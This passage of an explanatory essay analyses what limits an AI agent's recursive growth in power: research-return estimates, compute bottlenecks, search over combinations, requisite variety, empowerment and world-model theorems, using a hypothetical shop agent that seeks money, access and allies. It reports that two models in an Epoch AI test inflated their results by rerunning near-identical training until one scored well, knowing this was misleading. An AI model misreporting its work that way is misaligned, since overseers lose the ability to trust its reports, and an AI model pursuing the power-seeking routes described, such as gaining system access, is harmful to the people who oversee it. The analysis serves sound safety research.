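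| Loop | Main delay | Odds that it accelerates | Room for growth in effective computing power |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software | About three months to train a new leading model | About 50% | About 10¹² times |
| Chip design | Many months to refit factories and make the new chips | About 65% | About 10⁶ times |
| Chip production | Years to build new factories | About 80% | About 10⁵ times, using energy on Earth |

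The software loop is the fastest but the least likely to accelerate. AI companies can automate software first because it is purely digital, but researchers may run out of easy improvements. The factory loop is the slowest because factories need mines, transport and construction, but it is also the most reliable. If robots can build and run all of that, twice as many robots can build roughly twice as much, and any improvement in the robots themselves pushes the exponent above 1, which makes growth accelerate.

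Chip design has the strongest historical record. According to 80,000 Hours, investment in semiconductors grew 18-fold between 1971 and 2011, while the computing power of a chip grew a million-fold. That is nearly five doublings of computing power for each doubling of investment. Forethought also estimates about five, but expects a lower figure in future, partly because chips are approaching physical limits.

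In Cunningham and colleagues' model, a loop's strength is the product of its links, so one very weak link is enough to make the whole loop weak. For example, if 1 percent more software efficiency makes AI 2 percent more capable, and 1 percent more capability raises the rate of discovery by 0.3 percent, the loop has a strength of 0.6. Loops can also help each other.

In the model, the strengths of separate loops add up after an adjustment for how much harder or easier each discovery makes the next. A research loop with an adjusted strength of 0.6 is below the threshold of 1, so it can't sustain an acceleration by itself. Neither can a revenue loop of 0.5, in which better AI earns money that buys more computing power. But together they come to 1.1, which is enough. An agent with several ways of gaining power could benefit in the same way, so showing that each of its loops would stall alone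 doesn't rule out a sustained acceleration.

### How much does more research effort achieve?

According to 80,000 Hours, the software loop depends on whether doubling the research effort going into AI algorithms, with the number of chips unchanged, at least doubles the algorithms' quality. Economists measure this with r, the number of times efficiency doubles when total research effort to date doubles.

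If AI does all the research, and doubling its efficiency doubles the amount it does, then the total research effort to date grows at a rate proportional to that total raised to the power r. The loop therefore accelerates if r is above 1.

*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, October 2026) makes a new estimate of r and collects several earlier ones. The last column of the table shows how long the next doubling of research effort would take compared with the previous one, calculated from each central estimate.

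| Field | Central estimate of r | Range | Time for the next doubling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computer chess | 0.83 | 0.53–1.12 | 13% longer |
| Recent AI models (Tadepalli) | 1.07 | 0.45–2.52 | 5% shorter |
| Computer vision, first estimate | 1.2 | 0.4–3.6 | 13% shorter |
| Computer vision, second estimate | 1.26 | 0.73–2.09 | 16% shorter |
| Language models, earlier estimate | 1.89 | 1.07–3.21 | 46% shorter |

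Most of the central estimates are above 1, but every range except the last includes values below 1, so we can't tell from this evidence whether the loop would accelerate. If the true value were 1.07, it would accelerate only slowly. These estimates also come from years when computing power was growing quickly, so they may not hold if software has to improve without more chips.

Tadepalli argues that r isn't enough, because AI research consists of many tasks and AI can do only some of them. AI has to improve in both efficiency, which is how much work it does per unit of computing power on the tasks it can do, and capability, which is the share of tasks it can do.

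The tasks that still need people become the bottleneck if AI improves only in efficiency. If it improves only in capability, it can work on more tasks, but the same computing power has to cover all of them. For example, a laboratory that can run the equivalent of 1,000 researchers can still run only 1,000 after AI learns a new task.

How much the need for human work limits research depends on how well some tasks can replace others. Suppose people still have to do a tenth of the tasks, and AI work on the rest is unlimited. If no task can replace another, research can be at most ten times as productive as it is with people alone, just as the customs inspection limited the shop. If tasks can partly replace each other, to the middling degree that Tadepalli uses as a baseline (0.61, on a scale where 0 means not at all), the same formula gives a limit of about 370 times.

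Tadepalli estimated capability from the length of tasks that AI can complete, measured by how long they take a skilled person. Since 2023, the task length at which leading models succeed half the time has doubled about every 131 days. This gave a return of 3.45 for capability, well above 1, compared with only 1.07 for efficiency.

Tadepalli then ran 200,000 simulations to allow for uncertainty in the data. Both returns were above 1 in 49 percent of them, and efficiency was the weaker of the two in 80 percent. Tadepalli points out that the 49 percent depends on which ranges the simulations use, so it is not the probability of an intelligence explosion. The model also leaves out the computing power that researchers need for experiments.

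In September 2026, Cunningham and colleagues asked whether the loop was already strong enough to sustain itself. They measured AI progress in points on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a score that combines many tests. By their rough calculation, progress would sustain itself if each extra point made AI research at least 15 percent more productive. Engineers at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, had reported that Claude made them about four times as productive. That works out to 9 percent for each of the 16 points the models had gained since February 2025. Even that is probably too high, because people tend to overestimate how much AI helps them.

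These results are compatible because one describes the loop now, while people still do much of the research, and the other projects recent trends to a time when AI does most of it. Cunningham and colleagues also think the effect per point is rising.

### Can researchers do without more computing power?

The largest omission in Tadepalli's model is experiments. AI could supply any number of ideas, but testing them takes chips. If clever researchers can get by with fewer or smaller experiments, a shortage of chips slows the loop without stopping it. Otherwise, adding researchers soon stops helping.

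In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) used spending by four AI companies (OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek) from 2014 to 2024 to test whether computing power and staff can substitute for each other. Computing power became much cheaper relative to staff during those years. If the two are good substitutes, the companies should have bought much more computing power per employee, but if each researcher needs a fixed amount of it, the ratio should have barely changed.

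Whitfill and Wu estimated the elasticity of substitution, which measures how strongly that ratio responds to a change in relative prices. Computing power and research labor are substitutes if the elasticity is above 1 and complements if it is below 1. Their first estimate was 2.58, so researchers could largely make up for a shortage of computing power.

Their second version accounted for realistic experiments needing more computing power each year as leading models grow. It counted the number of near-full-size experiments a company could run instead of its raw computing power. The estimate then fell to −0.10, statistically no different from zero, which would mean that extra researchers are useless without extra experiments.

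The two results lead to opposite forecasts. Under the first, the software loop accelerates if new ideas don't become harder to find too quickly, which Whitfill and Wu consider plausible. Under the second, it accelerates only if each discovery makes the next so much easier that progress would take off even with a fixed number of human researchers. Whitfill and Wu consider that fairly implausible, and evidence from other industries supports their view.

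The data are too thin to choose between the two. They cover only 27 company-years, and one of the most important figures is a guess. According to a press report, OpenAI spent a third as much on computing power for research as for training in 2024, and Whitfill and Wu applied that ratio to every company in every year. Cunningham and colleagues cite a very different estimate, that 90 percent of OpenAI's research and development computing power that year went to experiments. Whitfill and Wu's results would hold if their ratio were wrong but constant, but if it changed over time, the second estimate in particular could be badly off.

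A laboratory could test this more directly by giving some teams more staff and others more chips, and comparing their progress. Cunningham and colleagues suggest this experiment and a cheaper version that uses AI in place of the extra staff.

### What AI contributes to AI research today

Companies' own figures show AI doing a growing share of the work. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that its engineers ship eight times as much code per quarter as they did between 2021 and 2025. In September 2026, Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* estimated AI's share of the company's AI research and development. Claude "leads" 26 percent of that work, according to Campbell's *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work* (2026).

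If the 26 percent is a share of working time, the rule for steps that can't be sped up implies that cutting that time to zero, with the rest unchanged, would make research only about 1.35 times as fast. The true effect could be larger, because AI also helps with work that people lead. Eight times as much code doesn't mean eight times as many discoveries, since engineers may write more code simply because it has become easier.

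*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes how the research group Epoch AI tested whether AI can make a discovery by itself. Epoch AI asked two leading models, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, to invent a new way to improve an AI model after its main training. Each had 3,000 hours of AI chip time and no internet access. Epoch AI compared their results with a recent human invention that neither had seen, in which a model learns from its own earlier mistakes.

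Neither method came close to matching the human one. Sol's achieved 35 percent of the human method's gain on a generous reading, but it also made training much slower. After adjusting for that and counting only legitimate improvements, Epoch AI put the gain at 15 percent of the human method's, and most of that seems to have come from copying earlier methods. Fable 5's method brought no real improvement.

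Both models also inflated their results by repeating nearly identical training runs until one scored well by chance. Their reasoning records show that they knew this was misleading.

Epoch AI then tried newer models that had probably learned about the human method in training. GPT-6 Astra rebuilt part of it and got the best score of any model, while Claude Fable 5.1 tried to rebuild it but gave up after several failed experiments. Neither matched the original method. So making the idea work was an obstacle, as well as coming up with it.

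The test is limited evidence about the loop because it covered only one problem and compared the models with a human idea that had succeeded, although many human ideas fail. AI also doesn't need to do whole projects alone to speed up research. The results may soon be out of date, since Owen and Bye say recent models score far better than those of a year earlier. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, likewise found fast progress in November, and added that progress is becoming harder to measure.

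The misleading write-ups may matter more for the loop than the low scores. If people have to check everything an AI researcher reports, faster AI doesn't shorten that step. If checking takes up a third of the time in each project, research can become at most three times faster. People have less to check when a computer can test the answer, for example by timing a program, and AI as Normal Technology's *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* notes that agents have made the most progress on such tasks. The loop may therefore speed up first in the parts of AI research that are easiest to check, while human checking limits the pace of the rest.

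## How does the number of possible actions limit the search for the next step?

Before an agent can reinvest its power, it has to find a worthwhile use for it. Each new capability gives the agent more possible actions, which creates opportunities but also makes the good ones harder to find.

Suppose the shop agent has ten levers and can use any selection of them together. There are 45 possible pairs. Each lever is either used or not, so there are 2¹⁰ = 1,024 combinations in all, including the one that uses none. Each additional lever doubles that number.

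| Levers | Pairs | Combinations of any size | Time to test every combination at one a second |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 45 | 1,024 | 17 minutes |
| 20 | 190 | about 1 million | 12 days |
| 40 | 780 | about 1.1 trillion | about 35,000 years |

The number of possible combinations matters less if the agent will settle for a good one instead of the best, because the difficulty of the search then depends on how common good combinations are. If one combination in a thousand is good enough and the agent picks at random, it needs about a thousand tests on average, whether it has 20 levers or 40.

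The agent can also build a combination one lever at a time, always keeping the addition that helps most. With 40 levers, that takes at most 40 + 39 + … + 1 = 820 tests. This works if each lever in a good combination helps a little by itself. It fails for a goal like importing pans directly, which earns nothing until the agent has all four levers it needs. Such strong complementarity makes the last lever very valuable, but it can also make it very hard to find, because there are 91,390 ways to choose four levers from 40, and three of the right ones earn no more than three of the wrong ones.

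### More ideas than anyone can test

Economists have studied the same problem in technology. *Recombinant Growth* (Weitzman, 1998) models an economy in which new ideas come from combining old ones, much as plant breeders cross existing varieties. Each successful new idea can then be used in further combinations.

The online essay *Taking a stab at some psychohistory* illustrates this with an economy that starts with 100 ideas and tests every pair. One pair in a hundred yields a useful new idea. The table shows the rest of the calculation, with each result rounded down.

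| Round | Ideas at the start | New pairs to test | Useful new ideas |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 4,950 | 49 |
| 1 | 149 | 6,076 | 60 |
| 2 | 209 | 10,710 | 107 |
| 3 | 316 | 28,034 | 280 |
| 4 | 596 | 127,540 | 1,275 |
| 5 | 1,871 | about 1.6 million | 15,720 |
| 6 | 17,591 | about 153 million | about 1.5 million |

If each test cost $1 million, the entire 2020 US economy of $21 trillion could have paid for 21 million tests in a year. That would easily cover the pairs in round 5, but only about a seventh of those in round 6. From then on, there are always more pairs than anyone can afford to test, so extra ideas no longer speed up growth by supplying more pairs. Weitzman concluded that growth is ultimately limited more by our ability to process ideas than by our ability to generate them.

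If we use the number of ideas as a measure of power, the growth exponent *k* is about 2 while the economy can test every pair of ideas, because the number of pairs grows with the square of the number of ideas. Once testing is the bottleneck, *k* falls to 1 if each useful idea funds a fixed number of further tests. If the testing budget never grows, *k* is 0 and every round adds the same number of ideas. A shop agent with 40 levers and time for one trial a week is already limited by testing, since trying all 780 pairs would take 15 years.

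The result also depends on the success rate staying at one in a hundred. According to the essay, growth can stop if ideas become harder to combine, or become explosive if they become easier.

### The best of K tries

In Weitzman's model, each combination either works or doesn't. In *Recipes and Economic Growth*, Jones (2022) instead gave each combination its own value and assumed that people use only the best one found so far. The question is then how quickly the best value rises as people test more combinations.

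Suppose the agent has tested K combinations, and their values are independent draws from the same distribution. The next draw is as likely as any of the others to be the best of them all, so its chance of setting a new record is 1/(K + 1), or roughly 1/K. The best value so far, Z, therefore tends to be near the level that only one draw in K exceeds:

P(value > Z) ≈ 1/K

Jones proved a precise version of this for nearly any continuous distribution. The outcome then depends on the distribution's tail, which describes how quickly very high values become rare.

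If the values have a thin tail, where the chance of a value above x is e⁻ˣ, then we can estimate the best value Z among K combinations by setting e^(−Z) equal to 1/K, which gives Z = ln K. An agent with N levers that tests all 2ᴺ combinations gets Z = N × ln 2, or about 0.69 × N. Each new lever therefore adds about 0.69 to the best value, no matter how many levers the agent already has.

If the distribution of values has a fat tail, where the chance of a value above x is 1/x², we can estimate the best value Z among K tested combinations by setting 1/Z² equal to 1/K, which gives Z = √K. Testing all 2ᴺ combinations of N levers gives Z = 2^(N/2), so each new lever raises the best value by about 41 percent.

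The table gives the level that one draw in K exceeds for these two distributions, as well as for the normal distribution (the bell curve) and the lognormal distribution, in which the logarithm of the value follows a bell curve.

| Distribution of values | 10 levers | 20 levers | 40 levers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 3.1 | 4.8 | 7.0 |
| Exponential (e⁻ˣ) | 6.9 | 13.9 | 27.7 |
| Lognormal | 22 | 117 | 1,150 |
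| Pareto (1/x²) | 32 | 1,024 | about 1 million |

Growth over time also depends on how fast the agent gains levers. If it gains one a month, the exponential distribution gives steady gains and the Pareto distribution gives exponential growth. If the number of levers grows exponentially, the normal and exponential distributions are enough for exponential growth, and the Pareto distribution makes growth explosive.

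Jones thinks the thin-tailed version fits the history of technology better. With a fat tail, a constant number of valuable new ideas each year could sustain exponential growth, but the yearly numbers of patents, breakthrough patents and academic papers have all risen substantially. However, this evidence is about whole economies, and a single agent's options could be distributed differently.

All these results assume that someone evaluates every combination. In Jones's model, people can evaluate an astronomical number of them without using up resources. *Taking a stab at some psychohistory* points out that if each test used resources, progress would slow down when the values of the combinations follow a thin-tailed distribution. In a standard normal distribution, for example, about one draw in six exceeds 1, but it takes more than 3 million draws on average to get one above 5.

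For example, say the shop agent can test a fixed 1,000 combinations a month. With the exponential distribution, its best value is about 9.4 after one year and 10.1 after two. With the Pareto distribution, the values are about 110 and 155, so even with a fat tail the second year adds less than the first. If the agent instead doubles its total number of tests every month, its best value rises by the same small amount each month with the exponential distribution and by 41 percent each month with the Pareto distribution.

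No agent can keep expanding its testing as fast as the number of combinations grows. The same essay describes a model by Agrawal, McHale and Oettl in which researchers become less able to sort through combinations as the combinations multiply, so progress slows but never stops. Agrawal and colleagues doubt that AI could remove this limit in the long run, because 266 ideas can be combined in about as many ways as there are atoms in the observable universe. But an agent that knows something about its options doesn't have to try them all.

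### What makes a search smaller?

Jones's draws are independent, so testing one combination gives no information about the others. Real options usually have more structure. Suppose the 40 levers form eight groups of five, and levers in different groups don't affect each other's value. Each group has only 32 combinations, so the agent can find the best overall plan with 8 × 32 = 256 tests instead of a trillion.

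Reusable parts help in a similar way. A plan with four steps and 100 options for each step has 100 million versions. If the agent can test each step separately, it needs at most 400 tests, and it can reuse the steps that work when it makes later plans. Mathematicians do this with Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check every step of a proof. According to the Simons Foundation's *From Trust to Verification* (2026), later researchers can reuse the smaller results that people add to Lean's library, so Lean becomes faster to use as more people contribute. When Anthropic's agents formalized Fermat's Last Theorem, the company reported that machine-written proofs are now robust enough to build on too.

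Experience can also produce good guesses about where to look. If an agent can discard 999 of every 1,000 combinations without testing them, while keeping the good ones, a search with 40 levers takes about as many tests as a full search with 30. *Taking a stab at some psychohistory* quotes the mathematician Henri Poincaré, who described invention as a process in which the useless combinations never even come to mind.

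Judging options well can matter more than examining more of them. In *Limits of the Technological Singularity* (2020), the chess program Stockfish chose moves in 100 half-finished games, examining twice as many positions each time. Beyond about half a million positions, another doubling changed its move only about 5 percent of the time. The paper concluded that vastly more computing power might make machines only modestly better at planning. But it also estimated that choosing a better move just 5 percent of the time is enough to win 60 to 70 percent of games. And it reported that AlphaZero, which uses a neural network to judge positions, had decisively beaten Stockfish in a long match.

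Finally, the agent may be able to make each test faster, which lets it get through more options but doesn't reduce their number. If a test takes a millionth of a second instead of a second, testing the trillion combinations of 40 levers takes 13 days instead of 35,000 years. But adding another 20 levers would multiply the combinations by about a million and bring the time back to 35,000 years.

### What the "no free lunch" theorems mean

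In 1997, David Wolpert and William Macready published theorems that people sometimes cite as a limit on general intelligence. The theorems show that any two search methods that never repeat a test perform equally well when averaged over every possible way of assigning values to a finite set of options.

Suppose an agent can try three suppliers, each either good or bad, which gives eight possible worlds. The first supplier it tries is good in four of them. The second is good in half of the worlds consistent with the first result, even if the agent uses that result to choose it. No strategy can do better, because one supplier's quality gives no information about another's.

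So no search method beats blind guessing without some assumption about the problem. But the theorems average over every conceivable world with equal weight, and almost all of those worlds have no pattern. In most of them, a supplier's price for a small pan would have nothing to do with its price for a slightly larger one. The actual world has many regularities, and an agent that learns them can do far better than chance. The theorems don't rule out a single method that works well across many real fields, and they don't limit how much power an agent could gain.

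They do imply that a skill carries over to a new field only if the two fields have something in common. Years of pricing kitchenware may help the shop agent price garden tools but help it very little in negotiating a lease.

### Mathematics, where a computer can check the answer

In 2026, AI solved some of the most famous open problems in mathematics. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) announced a proof that, under the equations that describe how fluids move, a fluid that starts at rest and is acted on only by a smooth force can develop unlimited speeds in a finite time. A group of roughly 10,000 AI agents found the proof in about 88 hours, after writing about 130 billion tokens (words or parts of words).

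That is a huge effort, but tiny compared with the number of possible arguments. A proof with 100 steps and ten options at each has 10¹⁰⁰ possible versions, so the agents must have had good ways to narrow the search. OpenAI staff helped by giving different versions of the problem to different groups of agents and including some easier problems. About 100 agents solved one of the easier problems, on fluids without viscosity, in around 50 hours. Staff then moved agents from other problems, gave them that solution to work from, and used OpenAI's tool Codex to pool the best insights from each group.

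GPT-6 Astra took another 17 hours to translate the proof into Lean and check it. *The part of Navier-Stokes no one is talking about* (Cook, 2026) roughly estimates that people would need 132,800 hours of work to do the same for the 166-page paper.

The full Lean check came after the agents had found the proof, but quicker partial checks can guide a search as it runs. In August, Anthropic described an attempt by Claude on the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 about the zeros of a function that describes how prime numbers are distributed. Claude's first 650 ideas all failed. It then spent a day and a half coordinating about 60 subagents, which ran thousands of numerical checks against known zeros and reviewed each other's work. They didn't prove the hypothesis, but they raised the known minimum share of zeros that satisfy it from 41.6 percent to 67.2 percent.

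On November 20, the Anthropic mathematician Levent Alpöge released a proof of the full hypothesis, found with Claude. Alpöge had noticed that two quite different ideas worked together in a simplified setting, and had identified the matching setting for the real problem. Claude supplied many of the decisive steps and much of the technical knowledge, but Alpöge's judgment about where to look had ruled out most of the alternatives beforehand.

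The Lean version is 17 million lines long, far more than anyone could read closely. But one independent program checked the complete proof in 3 minutes and 15 seconds on 64 processor threads, according to Sutherland's *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). A day after the release, the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified that the proof was correct.

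Part of that certification still needed human judgment. A computer can confirm that a proof establishes a formal statement, but experts had to confirm that the statement correctly expressed the Riemann hypothesis. The shop agent would face a similar problem if it judged a new web page by clicks, because it could count them quickly and exactly and still choose a page that loses money.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, quotes Yudkowsky's view that the methods behind the proof should make AI very good at anything people can definitely test, including making better AI. How far this holds for making better AI depends on how much of AI research has results that are easy to test.

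### Research with slow and unclear feedback

In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) studied work for which no automatic test exists. They took the central questions of two unpublished papers that human researchers had submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. One paper was about the personas of language models, and the other was about detecting when a model's data have changed. An agent running Claude Opus 4.8 worked on each question for six days, with $3,000 to spend on using the model and additional computing power for experiments. The papers' original authors then graded the results as conference reviewers would.

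They rejected both papers, scoring them 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents had completed all the engineering, including hundreds of experiments, and their early hypotheses were similar to the authors' own. But the agents dropped the most ambitious ideas after small, weak tests. The agent working on personas had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on an approach after five.

Suppose one approach in ten is good, but a quick test wrongly rejects a good approach 60 percent of the time. An agent that tests each approach once will probably miss the good one. If it gives up on an approach only after three independent failures, the chance of rejecting the good one falls to about 22 percent, but the search can take three times as long.

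Both agents left more than half of their model budget unspent, so more resources would not have solved the problem. AI reviewers also raised many of the objections that the human experts later made, and the agents' own reviewer never accepted a draft in fifteen rounds of revision. But the serious objections were mixed with many minor ones, and the agents mostly responded by adding caveats instead of trying something new.

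The study covers only two papers, and the graders knew that an AI had written them. Kirgis and colleagues repeated one of the experiments with GPT-5.6 Sol and saw nearly all the same failures, though companies have since released stronger models. They acknowledge that nobody knows how much of AI development depends on open-ended questions like these. Much of it may consist of improving a known score, and agents have already beaten human experts at several such tasks.

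### What is the search for money, access and allies like?

Parts of the search for money are close to the mathematical case. The shop agent can show different web pages to different customers and count the sales, although the counts are noisy. If one page sells to 5 percent of visitors and another to 6 percent, the agent needs about 8,000 visitors per page to tell them apart by the usual statistical standards. With 1,000 visitors a day, each version takes about eight days, and testing all 45 pairs of ten possible changes would take a year. Testing a single new product line might also take a year.

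Access can fall into either category. An agent looking for a way into a computer system may be able to run the same software on its own machine, where each attempt takes very little time or money and clearly works or fails. If it needs a bank or an employer to grant the access, it may wait weeks for an answer and never learn why it was refused.

Finding allies is more like open-ended research. A supplier's friendly reply could show interest or only politeness, and the agent may not find out which until it needs a favor. It also can't try 45 different first approaches on the same person. An agent that writes to thousands of strangers can measure which message gets the most replies, but replies are a poor predictor of who will stay loyal when helping becomes difficult.

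The agents in Kirgis and colleagues' study had to answer a set question, but an agent that just wants more power can often choose the actions that are easiest to test. It could earn money from small, measurable improvements and find technical access by trial and error, leaving the uncertain work of persuading people until later. It can't postpone that work when the next step depends on one particular person, such as the landlord of the only suitable warehouse. The agent could still rehearse the negotiation thousands of times with a simulated landlord, but this would help only if the simulation behaved like the real landlord.

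## How does a complex environment limit control?

Rehearsing with a simulated landlord helps only if the agent has an accurate picture of the real one, and some environments are much harder to picture than others. An environment can be complex because it produces many different situations, because it hides important facts, or because its parts affect each other. The shop agent faces all three. Its deliveries can go wrong in dozens of ways, and it can't see that a supplier is close to bankruptcy. Cutting the price of a pan also changes how fast the warehouse empties, how long customers wait and what they write in their reviews.

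### More problems than responses

The psychiatrist Ross Ashby (1956), in *An Introduction to Cybernetics*, described a limit on control that depends only on the number of possible problems and responses. Suppose 64 different problems can affect the shop's deliveries, because each of its eight suppliers can have eight kinds of fault. The agent has eight possible responses, and the same response to two different problems always leads to different results. At least one response must therefore cover eight or more problems, which lead to at least eight different results. The agent wants only one result, pans that arrive on time, but it can't narrow the possible results to fewer than eight.

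Ashby called this the law of requisite variety. Variety is the number of distinct possibilities, here measured in bits, where each extra bit doubles the number. Principia Cybernetica Web's *The Law of Requisite Variety* gives the general form:

V(E) ≥ V(D) − V(R) − K

V(D) is the variety of the disturbances, V(R) that of the responses and V(E) that of the results. K is the variety that a passive buffer absorbs. The example has 64 disturbances (6 bits) and eight responses (3 bits), which leaves at least 3 bits, or eight results. A week's spare stock would act as a buffer by making short delays harmless without any action by the agent. If the stock absorbed one bit, the minimum would fall to 2 bits, or four results.

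Extra responses help only if the agent can tell the problems apart. Suppose it has 64 responses, but its tracking system sorts all the problems into eight categories. It can then choose a response only by category, so at least eight results remain.

The law of requisite variety depends heavily on the assumption that no response works equally well for two problems, which is often false. For example, a full refund settles a complaint about a dent, a scratch or the wrong color. *The Status of Requisite Variety* (Dewhurst, 1991) calls the law a "limited tautology" that ignores many contrary cases but is useful for some control problems. An agent that keeps expanding still has to find new responses as fast as it meets new problems, or find responses that work for many problems at once.

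### Hidden facts and interacting parts

When important facts are hidden, a good plan has to cover everything the agent might learn along the way. Suppose the agent sends a supplier one of two messages each day and then either gets a reply or doesn't. A full plan needs a choice of message for every possible sequence of replies and non-replies so far.

| Days | Situations the plan must cover | Possible plans |
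|---|---|---|
| 3 | 7 | 128 |
| 5 | 31 | about 2.1 billion |
| 10 | 1,023 | about 10³⁰⁸ |

If the agent could see everything relevant about the supplier, the problem would be far smaller. It could start from the last day and work backward, choosing the best message for each state the supplier might be in. With ten states and ten days, that takes only 100 small choices.

Planning with hidden facts over a fixed number of steps is PSPACE-complete, which means that any problem a computer can solve with a modest amount of memory can be rewritten as a planning problem of this kind. Such problems include perfect play in large versions of some board games. A method that always found the best plan quickly would therefore solve all these problems quickly.

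But this describes the hardest cases, and the kitchenware trade is unlikely to be one of them. After ten days there are 1,024 possible sequences of replies, but the agent may only need to know how many messages the supplier answered, which has 11 possible values. It can also place a small trial order to uncover a hidden fact, or settle for a good plan instead of the best one.

An agent that can't tell two situations apart can sometimes succeed by acting at random. Cifuentes (2026), in *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity*, describes two situations that look identical but need different actions. A phone menu would be like this if it played the same recording at both of its levels but the caller had to press 1 at the first and 2 at the second. An agent that always answers the recording with the same key never gets through. If wrong keys have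 no effect, an agent that presses 1 or 2 at random gets through after four presses on average.

Interacting parts make an environment harder to learn about. Ashby argued that scientists can't vary one factor at a time when changing one immediately changes others. Suppose 20 yes-or-no facts describe the shop's market. If they are independent, the agent needs to learn 20 probabilities. If each depends directly on at most two others, it needs no more than 80. If every combination of facts can have its own probability, it needs 1,048,575. How the parts connect can therefore matter much more than how many there are.

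### Measuring control in bits

Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv, in *All Else Being Equal Be Empowered*, proposed a measure of control that takes account of both what an agent can do and what it can see. Empowerment is the greatest amount of information that an agent's actions can carry to its later observations:

empowerment = max I(A; S)

A is the agent's action or series of actions, and S is what it observes afterward. I is their mutual information, the number of bits by which knowing one reduces uncertainty about the other. The maximum is over all ways of choosing the actions. If each action has only one possible result, empowerment is the base-2 logarithm of the number of results the agent can tell apart. An agent with a hundred actions that all lead to the same observation has an empowerment of zero.

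Suppose the shop agent's only lever is a message that tells a supplier either to ship or to wait. If the supplier always obeys and the agent can see what happens, the lever gives it 1 bit. If the supplier does the opposite 11 percent of the time, the figure is

1 + 0.11 × log₂ 0.11 + 0.89 × log₂ 0.89 ≈ 0.5 bits

The agent would need two such suppliers that fail independently to have as much control, in this sense, as one reliable supplier would give it. A supplier that half the time did the opposite of what the agent asked would give it no control.

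An agent can lose control when facts are hidden from it, even if every action works. *Changing the Environment Based on Empowerment as Intrinsic Motivation* (Salge, Glackin and Polani, 2014) gives the example of an agent that can move in four directions on an endless grid. The agent has 2 bits of empowerment if it knows where it is, but none if it has no idea, because it can't predict where any move will take it.

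A more complex environment can also give an agent more control. Klyubin and colleagues calculated the empowerment of an agent that makes five moves on an empty grid. It can reach 61 cells, so its empowerment is 5.93 bits. A fixed box nearby blocks some paths and lowers this to as little as 5.86 bits. If the agent can push the box, its empowerment rises to as much as 7.79 bits, because it can produce about 221 different combinations of its own position and the box's. On the empty grid, it would need ten moves to have that many options. But an agent that can't see the box gains no empowerment from being able to push it.

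Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv noted in *Keep Your Options Open* (2008) that on a uniform grid, empowerment grows only with the logarithm of the number of moves, but jumps when a movable object comes within the agent's reach. An agent can therefore gain much more control from a new kind of thing to act on than from more of the same territory.

However, bits of control don't measure how much a choice matters. The online essay *Empowerment is (almost) All We Need* points out that a command that repeats whatever an agent types would give the agent high empowerment but little real power. It also notes that anyone with an internet connection could, in principle, type a sequence of characters that gives them control of billions of dollars in cryptocurrency. The formula counts this as an available action, although nobody can feasibly work out what to type.

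### Longer goals need a better model

Carlsmith's definition of a power-seeking system required it to have a model of the world. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, proved that under certain conditions an agent can't be good at a wide range of multi-step goals without one, even if nobody designed it to have a model. The theorem assumes the following:

- The environment has a finite number of states, and the agent can get from any state to any other.
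- What happens next depends only on the current state, the agent's action and chance, and the probabilities never change.
- The agent has at least two actions, sees the full state and doesn't act at random.
- For every goal made up of at most *n* steps, its chance of success is at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance.

The proof works by giving the agent a series of choices. Say the shop agent must place 100 orders with a supplier, but first has to bet on whether more than 70 will arrive on time. A competent agent picks the more likely outcome. If we repeat this with other numbers and the agent switches from yes to no at about 80, the supplier delivers about 80 percent of orders on time. The agent's choices therefore reveal this fact about its environment, and similar choices reveal the rest.

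If the true probability of an event is P, the error in the probability recovered from the agent is at most

√(2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)))

The table shows this limit for an event that happens half the time.

| Steps in the longest goals | Agent at least 90% as successful as the best | Agent at least 10% as successful as the best |
|---|---|---|
| 11 | 0.24 | 0.71 (no real limit) |
| 101 | 0.07 | 0.22 |
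| 1,001 | 0.02 | 0.07 |

Goals a hundred times as long require a model about ten times as accurate. Even an agent that usually fails must have a fairly accurate model if its goals are long enough. But the agent may miss rare events. For an event with a probability of 0.001, the error limit in the bottom row of the middle column is about 0.0015, so an agent could treat the event as impossible.

Richens and colleagues also proved that an agent that optimizes only for the immediate result of its next action doesn't need such a model. They then tested their method on agents in a random environment with 20 states and five actions. As the agents learned to handle longer goals, the average error fell roughly as the theorem predicts, even though every agent failed completely at some goals.

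This result matters for the loop because new levers often bring an agent into parts of the world it doesn't know. Richens and colleagues concluded that an agent's ability to take on new tasks is limited by its ability to learn how the world works. Where it can't learn a good model in advance, it has to learn by acting, and can learn only as fast as the environment responds. A shop agent that has mastered online sales would still have to learn how property leases work before it could make reliable plans that involve them.

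The theorem applies to agents that are good at many goals, but an agent could gain a lot of power while being good at only a few. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) also notes that a model needs to capture only the properties relevant to its purpose. For example, the shop agent can ignore facts about the landlord that don't affect the lease.

Cifuentes extended the theorem to agents that act at random or can't see the full state, provided they are more than half as successful as the best possible agent. But this version assumes that the goals concern the true state of the environment. An agent whose goals concern only what it observes may not need to know the true state. The result may also fail if the agent has to achieve its goals quickly.

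An older theorem, from *Every good regulator of a system must be a model of that system* (Conant and Ashby, 1970), seems to support the same conclusion. Richens and colleagues object that, under this theorem, even an agent that took the same action in every state would count as having a model.

### Where is power in a maze?

An agent that needs only a few parts of a complex environment has much less to learn. Edouard Harris studied which parts matter by calculating POWER, Turner and colleagues' measure, for an agent on several small grids, including a 3 × 3 square, a maze with 31 cells and an irregular layout with 220. Each cell had a random reward between 0 and 1, and Harris varied the discount rate from 0.01 to 0.99 to compare short-sighted agents with far-sighted ones.

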